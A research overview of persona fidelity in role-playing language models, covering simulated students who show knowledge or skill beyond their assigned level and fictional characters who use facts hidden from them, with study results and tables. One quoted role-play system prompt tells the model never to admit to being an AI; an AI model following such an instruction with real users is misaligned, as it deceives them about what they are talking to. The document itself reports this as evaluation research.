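# Persona fidelity in role-playing language models: why superior knowledge breaks a character and how pipelines can hold it

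## What it means for a model to stay in character

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Because the training text includes many kinds of speech, a model can also speak as a particular character, such as a detective in a game, Julius Caesar, or a nine-year-old stuck on her homework. This character is the model's persona, and persona fidelity is how closely the model's behaviour matches it, in knowledge and errors as well as style. Much of the difficulty is in matching the knowledge. To play the nine-year-old, for example, a model that can answer medical licensing questions has to make the subtraction mistakes that particular child would make, throughout the lesson.

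### How a model gets a persona

The developer usually describes the persona in the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, tested a prompt that begins "You are simulating a 5th-grade student in Norway taking a reading comprehension test." It then asks for the answers of a typical 10- or 11-year-old, adds that the student may not always be right, and supplies the text and the question. Prompts for fictional characters tend to be longer. One that *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) prints in full tells the model never to step out of character, to put speech in quotation marks and narration in asterisks, and never to admit to being an AI. Games often add a record of who is in the scene, who can hear whom, and which languages each character speaks.

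When a teacher types a question, the software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new question into one long text, and the model writes its reply a small piece at a time. The software then adds the reply to the history and repeats the process for the next question.

This procedure takes no knowledge away from the model, because the prompt adds text without changing the parameters, the numbers in which training has stored the model's abilities. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes the simulator, meaning the model together with the procedure that picks its words, from the characters, or "simulacra", that it generates, and describes the simulator as far more powerful than any of them. Developers can also train a persona into the parameters. The survey *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the two methods can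 work together, but prompting needs no training run, and a new character needs only a new description.

### Why people build simulated students

A simulated student is a program that produces a learner's answers, errors and dialogue. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collects 73 papers on simulated students built on language models and sorts them by purpose: 23 generate data, 19 provide partners to learn with, 17 train teachers and 14 evaluate teaching material.

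Trainee teachers get few hours with real classes and cannot choose which difficulties their students will have. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, study simulators in which teachers question a simulated first-, third- or fifth-grader about a piece of work. In the third-grade exercise, the teacher tries to find out how the child is thinking, so the exercise is of little use unless the child's reasoning stays consistent.

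Developers of AI tutors have a similar need, except that the teacher is a program. *StudentSim* (2026) describes tutors trained by reinforcement learning, which are rewarded when their guidance leads the simulated student to the right answer. If the student gives in to any correction, the tutor will be rewarded even for bad teaching.

Test makers must know how hard a question is before they can use it, and they traditionally find out by trying it on large groups of people. Simulated candidates would be far cheaper, but they would be useful only if they failed the questions that people fail. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used American medical licensing questions that had each been tried on more than 300 medical students.

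In learning by teaching, the human plays the teacher and learns by explaining. HypoCompass, a system for programming courses that Yuan and colleagues describe, presents the learner with an agent whose code has a bug. The agent may write code but may not suggest what is wrong, because finding the bug is the learner's job. Some designers want the model to use its expertise in the background to steer the learner. The limit then applies to what the simulated pupil says, while the rest of the program can draw on more knowledge.

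Simulated students existed before language models, and the early ones knew nothing beyond what their character was supposed to know. SimStudent, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 2000s, learned its rules from the tutoring it received. In Betty's Brain, from Vanderbilt University, children taught a cartoon character by drawing a map of causes and effects, and Betty answered questions by following the links. If nobody had drawn a link from algae to oxygen, Betty could not use one. But Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla (2025) recount in *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* that designers of rule-based tutors had to foresee and catalogue every error by hand, and that hand-written rules captured little of the variety of real learners. A language model produces the dialogue with almost no work from the designer, who instead has to limit what the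 simulated student knows.

### A pupil who never borrows

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) gives the example of a pupil who works out 182 − 125 and gets 63 instead of 57. In each column, the pupil has taken the smaller digit from the larger: 5 − 2 = 3 in the ones, 8 − 2 = 6 in the tens, and 1 − 1 = 0 in the hundreds. This is a misconception rather than a slip, because the pupil is following a stable wrong rule that produces predictable errors.

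Xu and colleagues give Raphael, their simulated third-grader, the same rule as a formula. For a three-digit problem *abc* − *def*, the digits of his answer are |*a* − *d*|, |*b* − *e*| and |*c* − *f*|. His profile also lists his skills, which are knowing subtraction facts up to 20 by heart, naming the ones, tens and hundreds places, and carrying in addition. He cannot borrow and does not know how to check a subtraction by adding. His knowledge boundary is the line between what he can and cannot do.

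Suppose a teacher asks such a pupil for 182 − 125. A faithful reply would be "63. Five take away two is three, and eight take away two is six." A reply that reveals the model's own competence would be "57. I can't take 5 from 2, so I borrow a ten." A random reply would be "Is it 91?" The teacher might expect a wrong answer from a weak pupil, but this pupil's method doesn't lead to 91, so she couldn't use that answer to work out the child's thinking.

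A model can also leak knowledge its character lacks while making the expected error. Xu and colleagues record a reply in which the simulated pupil volunteers that it probably went wrong by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one each time, but a child who could say that would no longer have the misconception.

A few more problems show why one answer settles so little.

| Problem | Faithful answer | Answer that leaks competence | Random answer |
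|---|---|---|---|
| 182 − 125 | 63 | 57 | 91 |
| 503 − 267 | 364 | 236 | 310 |
| 187 − 125 | 62 | 62 | 48 |
| 18 − 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

Raphael's wrong rule gives the right answer to 187 − 125 because no column needs borrowing, and he answers 18 − 9 from memory. A simulator that fails these two problems to seem weak is as much out of character as one that solves the problems he would get wrong.

### Four senses of "in character"

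People who call a simulated pupil convincing may mean only that it sounds right, with short sentences, a child's words and some hesitation. Models don't always manage even this. *StudentSim* cites instructors who found simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language. But a model can also sound right and fail in other ways. GPTeach, a practice tool for university teaching assistants, used excerpts from real conversations to capture the tone of a struggling beginner, yet Yuan and colleagues report that its students still sometimes solved the programming problem too quickly. The survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that instructions about style are not enough to keep a character stable over many turns.

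A separate requirement is that the model know what the character knows and no more. A model playing Raphael must not know how to borrow in subtraction, but it must know his number facts. It must also make the right errors, because two pupils who can't borrow may go wrong differently. One might subtract the top digit from the bottom one while the other leaves the column blank, and a teacher would need to say different things to them.

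The fourth sense is changing for the right reasons, which can be seen only when someone responds to the character. Do and colleagues argue that a faithful pupil should give up 63 when the teacher addresses his misconception. He should not move straight to 57 just because the teacher says "that's not right, try again" or corrects a mistake he never made. He may instead defend his method or be confused. A model that has the answer available can produce 57 after any of these remarks and still sound like a child by adding "oh, I see!".

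Yuan and colleagues turn much of this into three requirements. *Fidelity of error* means that the simulator consistently applies its assigned misconception to the problems it affects, so 503 − 267 must come out as 364. *Epistemic consistency* means that mistakes and explanations follow from the stated limits of the pupil's knowledge and stay stable across problems of the same structure and over many turns. A pupil who volunteers a diagnosis of his own error fails this requirement. *Boundary of competence* means that outside the misconception the pupil performs at his assumed level, without expert shortcuts or random errors. The last two rows of the table test for this.

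Tone is not one of the three requirements. Neither is change, but the paper asks designers to declare how, if at all, the pupil's knowledge develops. It also grades systems on five levels by how fully they specify the learner. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper does not test it in experiments. Still, it replaces a general idea of "a weak student" with a written specification to compare replies against. Without one, it is hard to say what a given reply violates.

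### Hard cases

If a model playing a weak pupil guesses correctly, its superior knowledge has not leaked, since real pupils also make lucky guesses. Random choice alone scored 38 per cent on the reading questions that Balog and Bakken used. Educational measurement has long allowed for luck. Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues note that Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, a 1994 method for estimating whether a learner has mastered a skill, includes a "guess" parameter *g*, the chance of a right answer without the skill, and a "slip" parameter *s*, the chance of a wrong answer with it. If *p* is the probability that the learner has the skill, the probability of a right answer is *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*. After a right answer, the probability of mastery becomes *p*(1 − *s*) divided by that sum.

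With *p* = 0.1, *s* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.25, as on a question with four options, one right answer raises the probability of mastery from 10 to about 29 per cent, which is weak evidence against the simulator. Three in a row, with no learning in between, raise it to about 84 per cent. An open problem such as 182 − 125 offers no options to pick from, so a correct guess of 57 is much less likely. The explanation usually settles whether the pupil guessed, because a pupil who guessed cannot describe the borrowing. The slip parameter also matters, because real pupils are not perfectly regular. A simulator that applied its wrong rule to a hundred problems without a lapse would be more consistent than any child.

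Fictional characters raise a parallel problem, which is distinguishing a character's inferences from the model's own knowledge. If a character sees Alex bend over a drawer, look around and close it, the character can infer that Alex is hiding something and later tell a friend so. But if the character says that Alex has hidden a silver key, and the key is mentioned only in a part of the scene description that the character could not perceive, the model has probably read it there, though it may have guessed.

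Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, distinguishes the use of hidden information from inference and guessing by writing each scene twice and changing only the hidden fact. For example, Alex hides a key in one version and a letter in the other. Everything the character can perceive is the same in both, so reasoning from visible clues or guessing should lead to the same replies. If replies across many scenes follow the change, naming the key in one version and the letter in the other, the information must have come from the hidden text. Zhang acknowledges that the comparison cannot show which individual replies drew on the secret.

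A simulated pupil may also learn during the lesson. For example, the teacher explains that the 2 in 182 is too small and needs a ten from the next column, and the pupil then answers 57. Do and colleagues consider this faithful behavior for a simulated student. For Raphael, it is a failure if the learning lasts. His profile has him follow the teacher's directions for the moment but return to his own method on the next problem, because the exercise trains teachers to draw out a child's thinking rather than to teach borrowing. The same answers can therefore be right in one system and wrong in another, so the designer has to specify whether the character's knowledge boundary may move during the conversation.

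How quickly a simulated student learns also matters. Yuan and colleagues warn of a "pedagogical placebo", a simulator that appears to master a difficult idea after one simple hint, which leaves novice teachers satisfied but teaches them a bad habit.

### Names for the failure

The literature has several overlapping names for the problem of a model knowing more than its character. Yuan and colleagues use *competence paradox* for the conflict in asking a broadly capable model to behave as a learner who knows only part of a subject. Balog and Bakken use *superhuman bias* for the tendency of simulated people to show knowledge and reasoning far beyond those of the person they represent. *Character hallucination* goes back to *Character-LLM* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023), which gives the example of an ancient Roman who should be confused by a request for Python code but starts programming instead.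 The term can mislead because a hallucination is ordinarily a false statement, and the Roman's code may be flawless. The relevant limit, as *CHARM* (2026) makes explicit, is the character's knowledge, not the model's.

The term *curse of knowledge* comes from psychology, where it means the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when reasoning about someone who knows less. Zhang applies it to characters who use facts hidden from them in the scene. Li and colleagues use it for models that still solve exam questions when told to act as weak students.

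Xu and colleagues use the term *competence leakage* when knowledge or skill from beyond the boundary appears in what the character says or does. The term applies to the Roman and the eavesdropper as well as the pupil, and it does not specify why the leak occurs.

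## Simulated students who answer above their level

Xu and colleagues call a simulated student over-competent when it shows knowledge or reasoning beyond the level its designer assigned. They call the opposite failure under-competence, as when a student cannot do something its profile lists as mastered. Fukuhara and Domingue (2026) use the term "over-knowledge". A single right answer may be luck, so most of the evidence comes from scores on hundreds of test questions or from conversations in which replies can be checked against the student's written profile.

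### A reading test with 2,359 real pupils

Balog and Bakken had reading-test answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. Each pupil had a 45-minute session, chose each text from a random pair, and got through about seven texts on average. The researchers kept only the questions a program can mark, which left 750 questions on 156 texts: 362 multiple-choice, 344 true-or-false, and 44 with boxes to tick, where only the exact set of right boxes counted as correct.

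They then divided the 80 classes into two halves. One half, with 1,198 pupils, was the target for the simulators. The other half provided a baseline for how much two groups of real pupils differ. For each of the 1,198 pupils, the researchers gave a language model their fifth-grader prompt and the questions that pupil had answered, without the answers. They did this three times with each of six models.

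The target pupils answered 68.7 per cent of their questions correctly. The table gives the results for everyone else.

| Who answered | Mean accuracy | Jensen-Shannon divergence from the pupils' scores | Correlation with the pupils' question difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other half of the pupils | 0.661 | 0.006 | 0.895 |
| Random guessing | 0.378 | 0.518 | 0.409 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.956 | 0.634 | 0.326 |
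| GPT-4o-mini | 0.958 | 0.646 | 0.315 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.966 | 0.679 | 0.241 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.972 | 0.713 | 0.290 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.974 | 0.732 | 0.255 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 0.985 | 0.773 | 0.246 |

Every model scored far above the children. Using an English prompt with Norwegian texts does not explain the gap, since Llama scored 96.3 per cent and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite 96.9 when the whole prompt was in Norwegian. The models exceeded the persona mainly in reading ability, since they had the text and needed little outside knowledge.

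### Why guessing came closer than any model

Jensen-Shannon divergence is a measure of how much two distributions differ. To use it on test scores, one sorts the real pupils' scores into bands and notes the share of pupils in each band (*P*), does the same for the simulated pupils (*Q*), and averages the two to get a mixture (*M*). Then

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ *D*(*P*‖*M*) + ½ *D*(*Q*‖*M*), where *D*(*P*‖*M*) = Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*),

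and the sum runs over the bands. The result is 0 if both groups have the same share in every band, and 1 if no band contains members of both.

Suppose a quarter of the real pupils fall in each of four bands, and all the simulated pupils are in the top one. The divergence is then about 0.55. It would be the same if all the simulated pupils were in the bottom band, because the formula compares the shares band by band and does not account for how far apart the bands are.

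This helps to explain why random guessing came closer to the children's distribution (0.518) than any model did (0.634 at best). Each pupil answered about 30 questions, so luck alone spreads the guessers' scores by roughly 9 percentage points on either side of their 38 per cent average, and some of them land among the weaker readers. The scores of a model that is right 97 per cent of the time vary by only about 3 points, and nearly all its simulated pupils end up in the top bands, while most children score lower.

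Guessing was furthest from the pupils on average accuracy, at 31 points below them, while the models were 27 to 30 points above. Balog and Bakken conclude from the divergence that the models lack explicit cognitive limits, not ability. That may well be right, but the comparison with guessing is poor evidence for it, because a population can do well on divergence just by being spread out.

The last column of the table shows how closely the simulated pupils match the children in which questions they find hard. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of difficulties lie on a straight line. Guessing beats the models on this measure too, probably because of the question formats. A guesser gets half of the true-or-false questions right and very few of the tick-box questions, and the children also did worst on the tick-box questions.

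The models' divergence was 0.64 to 0.70 on questions about finding information, but only about 0.28 on questions that ask for interpretation or judgement. Balog and Bakken attribute this to more human-like errors on the harder questions, and the difficulty correlations do rise there. But the gap in average accuracy was about the same for both kinds (28 and 29 points). Only 82 of the 750 questions asked for interpretation or judgement, so a pupil would have met about three of them. With so few questions, many real children also get full marks, which by itself brings the distributions closer.

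### One persona for every pupil

A weakness of the design is that all 1,198 simulated pupils had the same persona, a typical fifth-grader, while the real pupils came from three school years and included good and bad readers. This must account for some of the missing spread, but it cannot explain why the simulated pupils made so few errors, because a faithful copy of one typical pupil would have scored somewhere near 69 per cent, not 97.

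A control experiment in the same paper gives a rough estimate of how much the single persona matters. Balog and Bakken changed randomly chosen correct answers from the models into wrong ones until the average score matched the children's 68.7 per cent. For Llama, this meant changing about 29 per cent of its correct answers. Every simulated pupil still had the same persona and the same chance of an error, yet the divergence fell from 0.679 to 0.102 for Llama and from 0.713 to 0.093 for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite. Between the two halves of real pupils, it was 0.006. Divergences are not additive, so the mismatch cannot be divided exactly, but most of it seems to come from the level of the scores. The lack of variety among the personas can account for little more than the remaining tenth.

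The spoiled answers also show that a good divergence proves little. They fell on easy and hard questions alike, and the rank correlation with the children's question difficulty was 0.065 for Llama and 0.090 for Gemini. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), a study of reading assessment, warns more generally that neither lower accuracy nor student-like wording ensures faithful behaviour, because the model may still choose different wrong options from those students choose.

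### Five algebra students with nearly the same score

An, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the persona in *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*. They used 379 multiple-choice algebra questions from the SAT, the American university entrance test, and wrote five student profiles. Three describe a near-expert, an average and inconsistent student, and a struggling student with low mastery of most algebra concepts. The other two describe a student who lacks the early material and one who knows the basics but not the advanced topics.

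With these descriptions in the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored between 96.8 and 100 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini scored between 99.2 and 99.7 per cent on every profile, so the struggling student did about as well as the near-expert.

An and colleagues then tried other ways of writing the prompt, with the Gemini model only.

| Prompt | Near-expert | Average | Struggling |
|---|---|---|---|
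| No student described | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Description of the student | 100% | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Skill level from 1 to 5 | 98.7% | 98.4% | 89.7% |
| List of skills, model answers as the student | 100% | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| List of skills, model predicts the student's answer | 100% | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Description, with step-by-step reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Description, with two worked examples | 100% | 99.7% | 96.6% |

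Asking the model to predict a student's answers, as a teacher might, worked better than asking it to play the student. However, the errors were not concentrated in the skills the student was supposed to lack. For the student without the early material, 8.8 per cent of the predicted answers were wrong, but the error rate on the skill the student had never learned was only one percentage point higher than on other skills.

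An and colleagues had no records of real students, so nobody knows what each profile should score. This hardly matters for the struggling student, since no plausible score for her is near 97 per cent. For the average student, we can say only that she should score visibly below the near-expert.

### Prompts that do lower the score

At least one model can answer below its ability when asked to. Balog and Bakken also tried a blunter prompt, which describes a weak reader who gets roughly 65 to 70 per cent of the answers right and makes believable mistakes on the harder questions. Llama's accuracy hardly moved. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite had been 28 points from the children's average and came within 7, and its divergence fell from 0.713 to 0.106. Its errors were also slightly better placed, with the difficulty correlation rising from 0.290 to 0.340. But the designer had to state the target score, which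 is what test makers use simulated candidates to find out.

A detailed list of gaps may keep a simulated student at its level better than a general label does. An and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Lu and Wang profiled each student by knowledge components, the single facts or skills that a task needs, and asked a model to predict the student's answers. On 20 questions, the predicted answers were right 85.2 per cent of the time where the profile marked the component as mastered and 11.0 per cent where it was marked as confused. The same approach produced a much smaller drop on the SAT questions. The two tests differ in subject, model and detail of the profile, so it is hard to say which difference caused the larger drop.

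Earlier work on models playing young children had mixed results. When Milička and colleagues (2024) had models play a one-year-old, GPT-4 gave more correct answers to logical questions than the older GPT-3.5-turbo, according to *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners* (Martynova, Macina and colleagues, 2025). Prompts that name a school grade also affect models differently. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) summarizes recent findings that naming a grade can change a model's score, but that with some models the simulated older pupils don't reliably outperform the younger ones. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities* (2025) examined whether simulated learners match the abilities of real ones in mathematics and reading. Its co-author Ekaterina Kochmar told Education Week (2025) that "the answer is in many cases, no" when asked whether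 models can be trusted to simulate specific types of students.

Scores that are too high do less harm when simulated students are used to estimate how difficult questions are. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had open models play whole classes of 4th-, 8th- or 12th-graders of varying proficiency, and estimated the difficulty of mathematics questions from their answers. They report promising results under the right conditions, and better results than asking a model directly how hard a question is. To rank questions by difficulty, a simulated class only has to fail the hard ones more often than the easy ones, which it can do while scoring too high on all of them. This does not help a teacher practising on one simulated child, because that child has to answer at the right level.

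### What leaks in a lesson

A simulated pupil can go wrong in more ways in a conversation than on a multiple-choice test, because it must explain its work, take hints and react to doubt. Xu and colleagues studied 130 transcripts in which human teachers questioned simulated pupils, with 3,339 pupil utterances. One of the three characters is Raphael, the third-grader who cannot borrow in subtraction. Cecilia, a first-grader, adds by drawing circles and counting on from whichever number comes first, and she does not know that 6 + 2 equals 2 + 6. Caleb, a fifth-grader, has identified a white powder as baking soda by comparing five properties. He believes that all five matter equally and does not see that fewer tests could have been enough.

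Human annotators had already marked the replies that violated a profile, and the new study sorted these violations into types. *Knowledge leakage* means that the pupil uses knowledge or a method outside the profile. For example, when a teacher asks Raphael to take 30 from 325, he says 295, but his rule should give 315. *Metacognition leakage* means that the pupil notices an error he should be unable to see, or learns when the profile says that he does not. The pupil who diagnoses his own habit of subtracting the smaller digit is an example. Under-competence also occurs. When asked to take 70 from 120, one Raphael said "I don't know", although his method should have given 150.

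| Scenario | Model playing the pupil | Violations | Knowledge leakage | Metacognition leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 1, adding (Cecilia) | GPT-4o | 181 | 36.5% | 7.7% |
| Grade 3, subtraction (Raphael) | GPT-5.3-chat | 251 | 66.9% | 12.4% |
| Grade 5, mystery powder (Caleb) | GPT-5.3-chat | 56 | 55.4% | 10.7% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that violations are predominantly towards over-competence in all three scenarios. The figures support this for Raphael and Caleb, but only in a weak sense for Cecilia, because the two kinds of leakage together make up at most 44 per cent of her violations. The rest were either under-competence or breaches that fit no category. An example of an uncategorised breach is Raphael answering "I like to solve it my way" when the teacher has only asked if he is ready to look at his work again.

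The figures also do not measure how often simulated pupils leak, because the researchers selected these 130 transcripts from a larger set for containing at least one violation each. The selected transcripts had about one violation for every seven pupil utterances, and the rate over all conversations must be lower. Xu and colleagues point out that they did not control how often teachers asked questions that invite pupils to reflect on their own thinking, so the small share of metacognition leakage does not show that models handle this side of the role better.

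### Replaying the same question

A test maker might hope to find such leaks cheaply, by putting single questions to the simulator before any teacher meets it. To see if that works, Xu and colleagues went back to cases of over-competence from Raphael's and Caleb's conversations. They took the teacher's last utterance before each failure and put it to a model again in four ways:

- The model gets the pupil's profile and the question alone. If the question makes no sense by itself, another model rewrites it as little as possible.
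- The earlier conversation stands in the system prompt, below the profile, and the question follows.
- The earlier conversation comes back turn by turn, as if the model had written the pupil's replies itself.
- The model plays the whole conversation afresh and gives its own replies, while another model adjusts the teacher's lines where they no longer fit.

They ran each case three times under each condition and counted how often the reply to the final question violated the profile again, whether or not the error was the same. The rates below are for GPT-5.3-chat, the model used in the original conversations.

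| What the model received | Subtraction | Mystery powder |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| History in the system prompt | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| History turn by turn | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| Conversation played afresh | 70.0% | 33.3% |

Asking the question alone gave the lowest rate in four of the five model configurations that Xu and colleagues tested. A simulator that passes when questions are asked in isolation may therefore still fail on the same questions during a lesson. The drop in the last row suggests that part of the effect depends on the particular words that preceded the original failure, rather than on the length of the conversation. But adjusting the teacher's line also changes the trigger slightly, so other explanations are possible.

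Every case was one in which GPT-5.3-chat had already failed, so its rate of 90 per cent does not mean that it leaks in nine lessons out of ten. The comparison may also make the other models look better than they are, because the questions were chosen for GPT-5.3-chat's weaknesses and not for theirs. The sample seems small too, since the published percentages would fit as few as 20 subtraction cases and 17 science cases.

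The ratings are also uncertain. Four language models judged whether each reply broke the profile, and humans settled the cases in which fewer than three agreed. A human reviewer checked about 200 replies on which at least three judges had agreed, and shared the majority's view on 81 per cent of them. The difference between 90.0 and 88.3 is therefore too small to mean anything, but the one between 90.0 and 61.7 is harder to dismiss. The judges also saw that a human had found fault with the original reply in every case. This may have made them stricter, although they were instructed not to assume that the fault had recurred.

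Model judges can also err in the other direction. In *Exploring LLM-based Student Simulation for Metacognitive Cultivation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) simulated students with poor study habits to train academic advisers. One student's profile described him as easily distracted, yet he told the adviser about the study plans he makes to relieve stress. A model judge gave a similar conversation 7 out of 10 and found the student's explanations coherent, but human experts found that the simulated students in these examples did not fit their profiles. The case also shows that a character can be too capable in ways unrelated to school knowledge.

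### What teachers noticed

Teachers complain about over-competence in simulated students, though often about other things first. Martynova and colleagues interviewed 12 teachers who had each tutored simulated sixth-graders in mathematics, 35 times on average. The model, GPT-3.5-turbo, had first produced a wrong solution and then played a pupil who believed in it. The teachers found the pupils' language too complex and technical for children, and two objected to the heavy use of formulas. They also said that a pupil's understanding sometimes jumped ahead instead of building up gradually, leaving the teacher nothing to guide. Some pupils gave up their wrong solutions too readily.

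The simulated pupils also talked too much. They produced 68 per cent of the words in these conversations, whereas real students contribute between 12 and 34 per cent in comparable recordings of lessons and tutoring.

Teachers rated 79 per cent of the full collection of 2,861 conversations as typical of a sixth-grader, and the interviewees rated overcomplicated solutions as fairly infrequent. The untypical conversations were longer, and the pupil overcame the confusion in only 43 per cent of them, against 83 per cent of the typical ones. On the whole, they were not the conversations in which the pupil was too clever. Many written comments mentioned pupils who repeated themselves. Teachers seem to notice a pupil who is stuck for too long more easily than one who learns too fast, which is a reason not to rely on their overall impression when checking for leaks.

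In *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (Cao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), 15 future teachers talked to "Josh", a simulated fifth-grader looking for a fraction between 2/3 and 7/8. Some said that he was "being too smart" or "talking too much", and that this made it harder to draw out his thinking. Two researchers then reviewed a fifth of the conversations and noted what made replies unconvincing. They found knowledge outside Josh's profile, explanations too complete for a child with a half-formed idea of fractions, formal terms, and uncertainty that came and went. In later versions, three participants noticed that Josh said "I don't know" about things he had evidently already worked out. Adding hesitation doesn't make a simulated pupil less competent, and a teacher who probes a little will still find the answer.

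### Next to real students' replies

These teachers had no real child's answer to the same question to compare with, but Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) had real students' replies in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*. They used online chats between human tutors and middle-school students on Eedi, a mathematics platform, and tested the simulators on 382 of them. For each student turn, they gave the simulator the real conversation so far and compared its reply with what the student wrote.

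They compared the two turns on seven measures:

- whether both do the same kind of thing, such as answering, asking for information or going off topic
- whether both are right or both wrong, when the tutor has asked a question
- whether both contain the same error, when the real student was wrong
- how far both change an estimate of the student's mastery of each knowledge component
- how similar they are in meaning
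- how many words they share, in order
- how likely the simulated turn makes the tutor's actual next reply

The fourth measure compares how the real and the simulated turn change the student's mastery. A separate model estimates mastery of each component before and after each turn, and the researchers sort the changes into five bins, from lowest to highest. The score is 1 if each component falls in the same bin for both turns, and 0 if the two bins are four apart for every component.

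Scarlatos and colleagues tried several prompts for simulating students, mostly with GPT-4.1. One gave a few guidelines on how students behave, another added a personality profile, and another added a sample dialogue. They also tried a version with GPT-5 mini that could reason before replying. The prompted students answered correctly more often than real students and asked for information more often. Their turns were also longer, averaging 10.9 words with a sample dialogue in the prompt, compared with 4.1 for real students.

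The prompted models matched the real student on correctness in 59 to 60 per cent of turns, slightly more often than models trained on real student turns. Most of the real answers were right, so a simulator that is nearly always right will often match them. But when the real student made a mistake, the prompted models made the same one in only 0.9 to 3.2 per cent of cases. Even with a summary of how that student behaved in that dialogue, which no designer would have in practice, GPT-4.1 reached only 18.7 per cent. Three evaluators with experience of teaching mathematics looked at a smaller sample and arrived at similar figures of 4.1 per cent for the plain prompt and 24.5 per cent with the summary.

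Over-competence does not explain all of this. Nobody could predict from a few short messages which mistake a particular child will make next, and a simulated student gets no credit here for making a different but plausible one. The trained models gave right answers at a rate much closer to the real students', but they still matched the error in only 5 to 8 per cent of cases.

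## Characters who use facts hidden from them

A simulated pupil mostly shows skill he should lack, as when Raphael borrows correctly, while a fictional character is more likely to use a fact he should not know, such as whom he will marry or where someone has hidden a key. That fact can come from the model's training, as when a model playing a medieval knight explains computers although nothing in the prompt mentions them. It can also come from the prompt. If a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics, the game may put their Spanish sentence into the prompt with a note that the character does not understand it, but the model can still read the sentence.

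The source of a hidden fact, whether the prompt or the model's training, matters to a designer, who can delete a sentence from the prompt but cannot easily remove the model's knowledge of computers. It also matters for measurement, because a researcher can change a fact in the prompt between tests, but not the model's training.

### Questions from the wrong time

Shao and colleagues had several language models play Beethoven and asked each how to write a quick sort, a standard sorting procedure, in Python. The Beethoven played by Alpaca, a small open model, answered the question. ChatGPT's Beethoven said he was not familiar with Python, but then compared arranging notes in a piece of music to arranging "the elements in a sorting algorithm". The researchers had trained a third model on scenes in which such questions baffle Beethoven, and its Beethoven asked what the words meant.

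Asking Beethoven about Python is an easy test, because the two are separated by two centuries. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests characters on their own near future. It places 14 characters from four series of novels, including *Harry Potter* and *The Hunger Games*, at particular moments in their stories. First-year Harry, for example, should not know whom he will marry. The prompt specified the moment and included an instruction not to mention anything later. The full set has 10,895 questions, and the main results come from a sample of 600. A model judge rated the replies using a note on what the character should know.

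GPT-4o's replies fitted the character's knowledge on 90 per cent of questions about events the character had witnessed, 74 per cent about events the character had missed, and 46 per cent about the future. GPT-4 Turbo's results were almost the same. Half of the questions about the future mention the event, such as one that asks first-year Harry how he felt when he and Ron took the flying car to school. A model that answers as if this had happened has accepted a false premise, but the interviewer supplied the fact. Answers to questions that leave the fact out, such as the one about Harry's wife, are better evidence that a model is using knowledge the character lacks.

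When Ahn and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo passages retrieved from the whole series, its score on questions about events still ahead of the character fell from 46.5 to 33.5 per cent. In another test, the model first worked out in a separate step whether the event was still ahead of the character. If it was, the software added a warning to the prompt, and the score rose to 92.5 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo could evidently place most events in time, but often did not when it was only asked to speak as Harry.

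Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, had models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked them about American presidents. When the questions concerned presidents after the character's death, Llama-3.1-8B said it didn't know 18.7 per cent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6 per cent. Llama gave an answer to 93.8 per cent of these questions, so it often said it didn't know and answered anyway. When asked to name the 46th president as Marie Curie, it said it didn't know and then added: "Let me ask my husband. Oh, he told me it's Joe Biden."

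These refusal rates reflect the models' default behavior, not disobedience, because the prompt included an instruction to output only the answer but none about what a dead person should know. Bai and colleagues accept that a designer might reasonably want a Marie Curie who can discuss the present.

### Recognising a limit and obeying it

A model may answer out of character because it failed to detect that a question was beyond the character's knowledge, or because it detected this and answered anyway. *CHARM* tests these possibilities separately. Its 40 real and fictional characters come from English-speaking countries, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. The 20 it classes as historical, including the film boxer Rocky Balboa, answer questions about modern things, people and characters.

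In one pair of questions, a model playing Shakespeare is asked about Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in *The Queen's Gambit*. The recognition question is "Do you know Beth Harmon?", and the right answer is no. In a separate conversation, the model, still playing Shakespeare, is asked who taught her chess. It chooses from five options: the true answer (the custodian of her orphanage), three false ones, and "I cannot answer that question", which is the only answer that keeps Shakespeare in character.

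The *compliance gap* is the share of cases in which the model recognises the limit in the first conversation but chooses a substantive answer in the second.

| Model | Recognises the limit | Declines to answer | Compliance gap | Gap, modern things | Gap, modern people and characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 72.1% | 65.0% | 78.0% |
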